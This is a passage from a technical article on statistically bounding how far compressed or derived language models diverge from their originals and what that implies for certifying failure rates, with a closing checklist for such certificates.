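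The divergence is also spread very unevenly over the tokens. Felicio found that on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, most tokens are nearly certain and a few account for most of the divergence. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) reports that the differences in a 3-bit reasoning model were largest at words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", where the reasoning can change direction. The 3-bit model also used such words more often. When the divergence is this concentrated, the normal approximation is less reliable and the true distance may be lower than the table suggests.

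### Answers that change while accuracy stays level

Developers used to check compressed models mainly by their accuracy on benchmarks. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) counted "flips", answers that change from right to wrong or wrong to right. Accuracy can miss these changes because equal numbers of each kind cancel out. The paper also found that flips correlate well with KL divergence.

In *Accuracy is Not Enough*, Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026) measured flips and the total variation distance for the first token after each prompt. The table shows their results on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning with two options per question, for two 4-bit weight formats. The uniform format rounds all weights the same way, and the mixed format keeps more precision in the sensitive parts of the model.

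| Model and format | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Flips | Distance at the first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, mixed | 78.8% | 77.6% | 3.26% | 0.009 |
| Mistral-7B, uniform | 78.8% | 76.9% | 4.08% | 0.030 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, mixed | 77.3% | 77.1% | 2.72% | 0.052 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, uniform | 77.3% | 77.2% | 4.08% | 0.215 |
| Teuken-7B, mixed | 68.9% | 69.2% | 3.43% | 0.136 |
| Teuken-7B, uniform | 68.9% | 68.7% | 4.84% | 0.560 |

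Both measurements give lower bounds on a trajectory distance, although Qamar and colleagues don't make this conversion. The original LLaMA-3.1-8B gives its own answer with probability 1, and the uniform copy gives that same answer with probability 0.9592, so the distance between their answers is at least 0.0408. Accuracy alone would show a difference of only 0.001.

The last column applies to freely sampled text. The distance never falls as the horizon gets longer, so the uniform copy of Teuken-7B is at least 0.560 from its original for answers of any length to these prompts, if text is sampled at temperature 1 from all tokens. This copy answers the test questions almost as well as the original. Test scores can be close even when the distance is large, because the test picks the option whose complete text is more likely, while the distance compares every possible next token.

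A model can also show no flips because it gives every question the same answer. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, two of the smaller models answered "True" to every question at every level of compression, so their accuracy stayed at 62.2% with no flips, even at 2 bits.

Always picking the most likely token doesn't bring the student closer to the teacher. A single changed token still makes two answers differ. Felicio found that the share of tokens for which the most likely choice changes is close to the average per-token distance, with a median ratio of 1.05. For an 8-bit copy, this is roughly 0.5% to 1% of tokens. If the changes were independent, at least 92% of 500-token answers would contain at least one change, and the average distance between the two systems would be at least 0.92. Felicio also found that changes tend to cluster, so the true share of differing answers is probably lower.

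We can't tell from how often tokens change whether the changes are harmful. Felicio compared two pruning methods, which remove weights instead of rounding them, on a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters. Both gave a divergence of 0.10 nats on GSM8K and changed almost the same share of tokens. One method reduced accuracy by 33.3 percentage points, and the other raised it by 4.8.

### Acceptance rates in speculative decoding

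Some developers already have data on per-token distances in their speculative decoding logs. Under the standard rule of speculative decoding, the large model accepts a token sampled from the small one with a probability of exactly 1 minus the per-token distance. If the large model is the teacher and the small one is the student, every rejection is evidence of a difference between them.

If the teacher checks every position, the expected number of rejections per answer equals the sum of the per-token distances, which is the summation bound's upper limit on the trajectory distance. At an acceptance rate of 95%, a 500-token answer has 25 rejections on average, so the bound is useless because the distance cannot exceed 1. To certify a distance of 0.05 for answers of this length, the teacher could reject an average of only one token in every twenty answers, which is an acceptance rate of 99.99%.

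Compressed models are far from this. A divergence of 0.108 nats corresponds, by Felicio's conversion factors, to a per-token distance of about 0.06 on mathematics problems and 0.12 on ordinary text. A typical 4-bit copy used as a draft model would therefore have an acceptance rate of 88% to 94%, or about 30 to 60 rejections per 500 tokens.

Felicio also tested whether distances measured on fixed text predict acceptance in practice. Across 43 pairs of models, the predicted acceptance probability was off by 1.3% on average when the draft was a compressed copy of the large model, and by 1.0% when it was a different model from the same family. That is accurate enough for choosing a draft model, but a certificate for 500 tokens needs an accuracy of about 0.01%.

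### Fine-tuned and distilled models

Good measurements for fine-tuned models are harder to find. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* gives approximate divergences on text fragments of about 970 bytes. Another user's apparently unchanged copy of Llama-3-8B was 0.003 nats from the original, and the closest fine-tuned version was 7 nats away. The base and chat versions of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model differed by 245 nats. Even 7 nats would give a trajectory bound of 0.9995 and an estimated distance of 0.94.

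There are reasons to distrust these numbers, however. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) also applied the same method to quantised models in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*. The median divergence was 0.44 bits per byte for 8-bit copies, 0.49 for 4-bit copies and 0.40 for fine-tuned models. At about four bytes per token, the 8-bit figure is 1.2 nats per token, over a thousand times Felicio's direct measurement.

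The scale also looks internally inconsistent. It puts 8-bit and 4-bit copies at nearly the same distance, although the direct measurements differ by a factor of 120. Small models trained from scratch with different random seeds are only about 0.1 bits per byte apart, which would make them closer to each other than a typical model is to its own 8-bit copy. Kishino and colleagues found that quantisation shifts related models in almost the same direction, which may mean that the method picks up a systematic effect other than rounding. The method may still be useful for mapping families of models, but its distances shouldn't be used in a trajectory bound.

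Fine-tuning also makes a model differ from its teacher in intended ways, and the trajectory distance does not distinguish these changes from unwanted ones. For example, if fine-tuning adds a harmless greeting to every answer and the teacher never used one, the distance is 1.

No one seems to have published measurements of the trajectory distance for distilled students as of late 2026. Felicio says the study didn't test distillation or fine-tuning, and warns that its conversion factors may not carry over to fine-tuned models. A student with a tenth of its teacher's parameters is probably no closer to the teacher than a 4-bit copy, which keeps all the parameters in rounded form.

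### Testing whether a service runs the claimed model

A related problem for customers of a model service is that the provider may secretly substitute a cheaper or more heavily quantised model. Several research groups have developed tests that compare the service's answers with those of the claimed model. These tests check whether the two distributions of answers differ but don't measure how far apart they are.

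Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) proposed such a test in *Model Equality Testing*. As Price and colleagues describe it, the test uses the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the similarity of answers between the two sources with the similarity of answers within each source. The test worked well in experiments but has no theoretical guarantee. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) later found that it is less effective at detecting subtle substitutions, such as when a provider runs the model at lower precision or swaps it only part of the time.

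Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) improved detection with a rank-based test. The customer runs the claimed model locally, scores its answers and checks where the service's answer ranks among them. If the service runs the same model, every rank should be equally likely. Price and colleagues note that the analysis of this test depends on assumptions about how the scores behave.

Finding no difference in a small sample proves little, because a small sample can easily miss one. Suppose a provider sends 1% of requests to another model, so the distance is at most 0.01, and a customer tests 20 answers. Any test that wrongly flags an honest provider 5% of the time will detect the substitution at most 23% of the time. Similarly, a student that prints a password in 2% of its answers has a 67% chance of not printing it in 20 answers.

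Tests can also miss larger distances. Checking whether two distributions over long strings are equal can take an astronomical number of complete samples, so every practical test checks for only certain kinds of difference. For instance, a test that compares the wording of answers might miss that an agent now deletes the wrong file. Finding no difference therefore doesn't establish the upper bound on the distance that a certificate requires.

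A positive result can also be misleading. vLLM and SGLang are 0.586 apart even when running the same weights, so a sensitive enough test would flag a provider that runs the promised model in different software.

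## Turning a distance into a claim about failures

Suppose the teacher is an agent that deletes the wrong file in one task out of 10,000, and the distance between it and its student over a whole task is 0.05. The student may then delete the wrong file in up to 0.0001 + 0.05 = 5.01% of tasks, about 500 times as often as the teacher. At a million tasks a day, the teacher would cause about 100 such failures and the student could cause up to 50,100. The student's true rate may be close to the teacher's, but the distance can't show this, because a student that copies the teacher in 95% of tasks and deletes the wrong file in the rest is also within 0.05 of the teacher.

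To lower the student's bound to two failures in 10,000, the distance must be at most 0.0001. By the normal approximation from the previous section, this requires a KL divergence of at most about 6 × 10⁻¹¹ nats per token over 500 tokens. The median 8-bit copy's divergence is about 14 million times as large.

### Testing the student directly

If the student fails with probability p on each trajectory, the chance that N independent trajectories contain no failure is (1 − p)ᴺ. For p = 1/10,000, this chance falls to 5% at N = 29,956, so about 30,000 trajectories without a failure show with 95% confidence that the student fails less than once in 10,000. For other rates, *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives 3/N as the approximate upper bound on the failure rate, at the same confidence, after N trajectories without a failure.

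If the student fails during the test, the developer needs more trajectories. The exact bound is then the Clopper–Pearson interval, which contains every failure rate that could plausibly have produced the observed count. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses it to certify a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence for a simulated robot. This takes 45 runs if none fail, 77 if one fails and 132 if three fail. Certifying a rate below one in 10,000 with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 trajectories with no failures and 47,400 with one. As with the distance estimate, the developer has to choose the number of trajectories in advance, unless they use an interval designed for repeated checking.

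Common safety tests are much smaller than this. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviews eight sets of harmful prompts, the largest with 2,100. If a model gives no harmful answers to those 2,100 prompts, its harm rate on such prompts is below 0.14% with 95% confidence. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 has a 73.1% chance of giving none on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 prompts.

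One set of trajectories can cover many types of failure. For 1,000 types named in advance, the developer can allow each bound a 0.005% chance of being wrong, so that the chance that any of them is wrong is at most 5%. This takes about 99,000 trajectories if no failure of any type occurs. A million types would take only about 168,000, because the required number of trajectories grows with the logarithm of the number of types.

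A developer can also run fewer tests by proving that a failure is impossible in most situations. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* describes this for ordinary software, where showing a failure rate below one in a billion would otherwise take about three billion runs. For an agent, the permission system might block file deletion in 99% of tasks. The developer then needs to test only the other 1%, and 299 clean runs on those tasks are enough to show that the overall rate is below one in 10,000.

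### Events that nobody named

Direct testing can't cover every event at once. The event "any answer that did not come up in the test" never occurs in the test, yet for long answers it has almost all of the student's probability. The required number of tests grows with the logarithm of the number of events, and k possible trajectories give 2ᵏ events, so the required number is proportional to k.

The distance covers every event, including those nobody has thought of. This is most useful when the teacher has a long record. Suppose the teacher has completed ten million tasks without a serious incident, and someone would have noticed any that occurred. Its rate of serious incidents is then below 3 in ten million with 95% confidence. On the same kind of tasks, the student's rate is at most the distance plus 3 in ten million, with the same confidence, even for kinds of incident that no test contains.

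Stored test logs also offer some of this protection. If the developer learns of a new type of failure from an incident elsewhere, they can search the student's old trajectories for it, and 30,000 trajectories without that failure still give the usual bound. But the failure type must be chosen without looking at the logs, because someone who has read them can always describe a failure they don't contain.

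No amount of sampling can certify a distance of 0.0001 when the true distance is 0.36. If the true distance were small enough, certifying it would be feasible. With an average of 0.00005, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 0.0001 only after about 600 million trajectories, but a sharper version of the inequality needs about 195,000. If the average is practically zero, the sharper version needs about 30,000, the same as direct testing. The developer would also have to average repeated readings of the probabilities, because noise of 0.03% per token is enough to make a model appear 0.004 away from itself over 500 tokens.

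### Estimating rare failures with fewer samples

Some failures are so rare on a given prompt that ordinary testing misses them. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put the 313 StrongREJECT questions to five models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked the most likely token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the questions. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the questions.

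To estimate such small probabilities with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues sample from an unsafe version of the model, which they create by adding a vector to its internal activations that makes refusals less likely. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. An answer that the original model is 1,000 times less likely to write than the unsafe one therefore counts as a thousandth of a failure. They estimated probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, and their estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples.

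These estimates are not certificates, because the importance weights have no useful upper limit. A kind of harmful answer that the unsafe version rarely writes could be missing from the sample and still account for most of the risk. The method also needs access to the model's parameters, and it relies on another language model to judge which answers are harmful.

A developer could apply the same reweighting to old tests of the teacher. In the A/B example at three steps, the student's probability of "at least two As" is the average likelihood ratio over the teacher's trajectories, counting those with fewer As as zero. This gives the correct value, (1.728 + 3 × 1.152)/8 = 0.648. But if the student sometimes prints a password that the teacher never prints, the teacher's records contain no such failure to reweight, so the estimate is zero. The distance estimator doesn't have this problem, as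 the earlier password example showed.

When the risk comes from unusual prompts, a developer can search for them in stages. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, generate random prompts, keep those that produce the most extreme behaviour, and generate variations of these. The estimated probability of the final behaviour is the product of the shares kept at each stage. For example, if the search keeps the most extreme 10% three times and 20% of the last group cross the threshold, the estimate is 0.1³ × 0.2 = 0.0002. Eshra and colleagues applied this method to extremely long and repetitive answers, using as few as 200 evaluations.

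The method keeps track of these shares, whereas red-teaming searches for failures without measuring how common they are. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) makes the same distinction: "finding one failure is not the same as estimating its probability".

### Comparing labels instead of text

Much of the distance between two language models comes from wording. A classifier can remove this part by giving each trajectory one of a few labels, such as "correct", "wrong", "refusal" or "harmful". If c(x) is the label of trajectory x, the distance between the labels is

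$$\mathrm{TV}_c(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_{\ell}\big|P(c(x)=\ell)-Q(c(x)=\ell)\big|$$

The label distance never exceeds the distance between the texts, because every set of labels corresponds to a set of trajectories, but it can be much smaller. In the A/B example, a classifier that reports only the last letter gives a label distance of 0.1 at every horizon, while the text distance reaches 0.976 at 500 steps. Daca and colleagues define a general family of such distances, each being the largest gap in probability over a chosen class of events.

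The developer needs only samples to estimate the label distance, and no token probabilities. With N answers from each model, Hoeffding's inequality gives, with 95% confidence,

$$\mathrm{TV}_c(P,Q)\le\text{observed label distance}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{N}}$$

For a margin of 0.05, this takes 1,199 answers from each model. That number doesn't depend on how many labels there are, because the inequality has to hold for only one set of labels, the one with the largest true gap. The observed distance is at least as large as the observed gap on that set.

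Chance differences in the counts push the observed distance up, and they push it up more when there are more labels. For two identical models with 1,199 answers each, the observed distance would be about 0.03 with four equally common labels and about 0.16 with a hundred. If every text had its own label, hardly any label would come up twice, so the observed distance would be close to 1 and the bound would be correct but useless.

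The classifier needs the prompt as well as the answer. Suppose a student sends every billing question to sales and every sales question to billing. If both kinds of question are equally common, each department still receives the same share of requests, so a classifier that outputs only the department shows no difference between student and teacher. A classifier that labels each answer "right department" or "wrong department" would show the difference.

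A label certificate also depends on the classifier's accuracy. If the classifier misses a fifth of the harmful answers and raises no false alarms, the true rate of harm is 1.25 times the measured one. The classifier may also be more or less accurate on the student's answers than on the teacher's, since the student may write differently.

When only one failure matters, testing the student directly is simpler. The label distance is more useful when the severity of each outcome is unknown or may change. If every label has a severity between 0 and 1, the student's average severity exceeds the teacher's by at most the label distance, whatever the individual severities are.

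*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) also compares behaviour instead of wording. It scores each answer between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity, and tests whether a changed model's scores differ from the original's by more than a chosen tolerance. When Llama 3's safety training was removed by fine-tuning, the test detected almost 80% of the changes even for the versions closest to the original, using up to 2,000 samples. It raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time. But the absence of an alarm doesn't certify that a change is small, because the test assumes that the models are within the tolerance until the evidence shows otherwise. Certification requires a test that starts by assuming the difference is larger than the tolerance.

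### A multiple of the teacher's failure rate

Total variation distance adds the same amount to every failure rate, which is why it gives such weak bounds for rare failures. A different kind of bound first multiplies the teacher's rate by a number γ of at least 1 and then adds a remainder:

$$Q(E)\le\gamma\,P(E)+E_\gamma(Q\,\|\,P),\qquad E_\gamma(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_x\max\big(0,\,Q(x)-\gamma P(x)\big)$$

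The remainder is the hockey-stick divergence, which adds up, over all trajectories, any amount by which the student's probability exceeds γ times the teacher's. The inequality holds because the student's probability of each trajectory is at most γ times the teacher's plus this excess. The divergence equals the total variation distance at γ = 1 and falls as γ rises. *Minimax Estimation of Discrete Distributions under Hockey-stick Divergence* (Ueno and Wolfer, 2026) describes its use in differential privacy, where it limits how much one person's data can affect a published result.

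In the A/B example at three steps, AAA has the largest likelihood ratio of student to teacher, 1.728. Setting γ = 1.728 therefore leaves no remainder, so no event is more than 1.728 times as likely under the student as under the teacher. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2024) points out that the divergence can be zero even when the two distributions differ, as they do here.

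Now suppose a program reads the three letters and sometimes crashes, with a probability that depends on the letters. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) defines the hockey-stick divergence so that it covers such random outcomes as well as fixed sets of trajectories. If the program crashes once in 10,000 runs with the teacher, the bounds on the student's crash rate are as follows.

| Multiple γ | Remainder | Bound on the student's crash rate |
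|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.148 | 0.1481 |
| 1.152 | 0.072 | 0.0721 |
| 1.5 | 0.0285 | 0.0287 |
| 1.728 | 0 | 0.00017 |

To estimate the remainder, the developer can use nearly the same estimator as for the total variation distance:

$$E_\gamma(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\left[\max\left(0,\,1-\gamma\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right)\right]$$

Every term lies between 0 and 1, so 600 trajectories again give an upper bound with a margin of 0.05. These trajectories have to come from the student, because the terms would have no upper limit with the teacher's trajectories. For an agent, the developer therefore has to let the student act and can't rely on the teacher's logs. The developer also has to choose γ before the test or divide the permitted chance of error among the values tried.

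This kind of bound could make a large difference for 8-bit copies. The next table uses the median divergence of 0.0009 nats per token over 500 tokens, a teacher that fails once in 10,000, and the assumption that the log-likelihood ratio is normally distributed.

| Multiple γ | Estimated remainder | Bound on the student's failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.0069 | 0.0079 |
| 20 | 0.0008 | 0.0028 |
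| 100 | 0.000001 | 0.010 |

With γ = 20, the bound is 28 times the teacher's rate instead of 3,600 times. These figures are rough because the remainder depends on the most extreme likelihood ratios, which the normal approximation may describe badly when a few tokens account for most of the divergence. If the estimate is right, about 7,000 student trajectories would certify a remainder below 0.002 and a failure rate below 0.004. For a single named failure, 748 trajectories without that failure are enough to certify the same 0.004 bound, but the 7,000 cover every event whose rate under the teacher is at most one in 10,000.

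Models that are far apart don't benefit much. Ueno and Wolfer use the inequality

$$E_\gamma(Q\,\|\,P)\ge 1-\gamma\,\big(1-\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\big)$$

If the total variation distance is 0.995, as it is for a 4-bit copy with quantisation-aware training, a multiple of 20 leaves a remainder of at least 0.9. Restricting sampling to the most likely tokens can also keep the remainder high. If the student emits a token that the teacher's settings exclude, that trajectory's term is 1 for every γ, so the remainder is at least the share of the student's trajectories that contain such a token.

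### Events in the first few steps

A claim about the start of a trajectory needs only a short horizon. If the first h steps determine whether an event occurs, then

$$|P(E)-Q(E)|\le\mathrm{TV}_h(P,Q)$$

where TV_h is the distance at horizon h. For instance, a developer might want to know whether an agent asks for permission in its first ten tokens. With a divergence of 0.0009 nats per token, Pinsker's inequality bounds the distance at ten tokens by 0.067, compared with an estimated 0.36 at 500 tokens. If the teacher fails to ask in 3% of tasks, the student fails to ask in at most 9.7%. Banse and colleagues derive guarantees for properties with a bounded number of steps from their discounted distance.

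A bound of 0.067 is still far too large for a failure that occurs once in 10,000, but the developer can combine the short horizon with a multiple γ. With γ = 2, the normal approximation would give a remainder below one in a million at ten tokens. The approximation is especially doubtful over so few tokens, so the developer would have to measure the remainder. Some students also differ from their teachers from the first token, where the 4-bit copy of Teuken-7B has a distance of 0.560.

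A bound on the first few tokens limits the failure rate only if those tokens determine whether the response is a failure. A model can begin with a refusal and then answer the question anyway, so a bound on its first ten tokens covers how often it begins with a refusal, not how often it ends up helping.

### Which prompts a bound covers

All of these bounds apply to particular prompts. If the developer draws prompts at random from a collection, the result is an average over that collection. Eshra and colleagues treat the probability of a rare behaviour as something that depends on both the model and the prompt distribution. Their estimates varied substantially between prompt distributions, and they advise against reading these estimates as rates for deployed models.

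A developer can allow for a limited change in the prompts between testing and use. If no prompt is more than five times as common in use as it was in the test, the failure rate in use is at most five times the bound from the test. The same reasoning applies to the average distance. But this adjustment doesn't protect against an attacker, who can send the same prompt every time, however rare it was in the test.

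Even an innocent rewording of a question can greatly raise the probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues asked another model to rewrite 309 of the harmful questions in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models under test. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19%. Ordinary sampling can easily check the higher figure but not the lower one, which is therefore uncertain. When they tested the highest-risk rewrites by ordinary sampling, these produced harmful answers after fewer samples, as predicted.

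Angell and colleagues also used estimates from some prompts to forecast the risk on others. If F(τ) is the share of prompts on which the probability of failure is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. If one prompt in 1,000 exceeds τ, 10,000 new prompts will almost certainly include one that does. They estimated F from 30% of the rewritten questions, and the forecasts were accurate when tested on the rest. But both sets of questions came from the same collection, so this doesn't show that the forecasts work for a new kind of prompt.

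A guarantee for every prompt requires a different approach. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, add a second, smaller model that has learned only from text on the permitted topic and never sees the user's prompt. They call it the guide. The main model proposes an answer y of N tokens, and the system accepts it only if the main model's probability for it is at most 2ᵏᴺ times the guide's, where k is a limit set by the developer. After T rejected answers, the system declines the request. For every prompt x, the probability that the system gives the answer y is therefore at most

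$$2^{kN}\,T\,G(y)$$

where G(y) is the guide's probability for y. An attacker can't raise this bound, because the prompt has no effect on the guide.

The bound can be extremely small for a single text. If the guide gives a 20-token off-topic answer a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰, then with k = 5 and T = 1, no prompt can raise the system's probability of giving that answer above about 10⁻³⁰. But there are so many off-topic answers that bounding the chance of giving any of them is much harder. At this length, the developer has to multiply the guide's total probability of going off topic by about 10³⁰, and the resulting bound is useless unless the guide almost never goes off topic. Emde and colleagues therefore certify the system on a list of example texts, but an attacker may be satisfied with a text that isn't on the list.

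### Derived models under the EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice allows a developer to rely partly on evidence from a reference model, but it doesn't mention distances between output distributions. The rules are in its Safety and Security chapter, which the European Commission says concerns only the few providers with the most advanced models. Providers can use the voluntary Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

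The Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* reproduce the exact conditions for a "safe reference model". A developer assesses each systemic risk, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control, separately. A model can serve as the reference for a given risk if it was on the market before the chapter was published, or if it passed the full risk assessment and the EU's AI Office has received the report. The developer must also know enough about the model, which is assumed under the Code for the developer's own models, and must have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

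A student then counts as "similarly safe or safer" for that risk if it meets three conditions:

1. The developer doesn't reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the risk could arise.
2. The student scores no higher than the reference model on benchmarks of general and risk-specific capabilities, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor increases that don't materially increase the risk.
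3. The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safety measures that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and has no other reason to expect one.

For the second and third conditions, the developer has to leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error and missing information. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or to complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.

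Meeting these conditions exempts the student from evaluation by independent outside experts for that risk, in addition to the exemption from publishing a summary of the model report. The glossary of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) specifies that comparisons between models refer to a single version of each, so a result for an 8-bit copy doesn't automatically apply to a 4-bit one.

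A bound on the distance could support the third condition, because it limits changes in tendencies that nobody has tested for. It can't replace the benchmarks in the second condition or the search for new risks in the first. A large distance doesn't disqualify a student, since the conditions concern risk, not wording. A distance averaged over ordinary prompts would be weak evidence, because many of the risks involve people who deliberately misuse a model.

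### A checklist for a claimed certificate

Anyone who receives a certificate for a compressed model can check it with the following questions.

- **Horizon:** Does it extend to the last token or action that the claim covers? If some trajectories run longer, has the developer added the probability of those trajectories to the bound?
- **Prompts:** Where did they come from, and does the bound apply to each prompt or only to the average? Can users choose prompts that the developer never sampled?
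- **Access:** Did the developer read exact token probabilities, average noisy ones or only collect samples? Did the trajectories come from the model that the formula requires?
- **Serving conditions:** Do the software, batch size, number format and sampling settings match those in use? Does each model give a positive probability to its own output when the developer scores it?
- **Confidence:** Did the developer fix the number of trajectories in advance? Does the stated confidence allow for errors in the teacher's failure rate as well as in the distance, and for every horizon, multiple or failure type that the developer tried?
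- **Events:** Does the bound cover all events, only the labels of a classifier, or only a list of named failures? After adding the teacher's own failure rate, is the result lower than what the same number of direct tests on the student would show?
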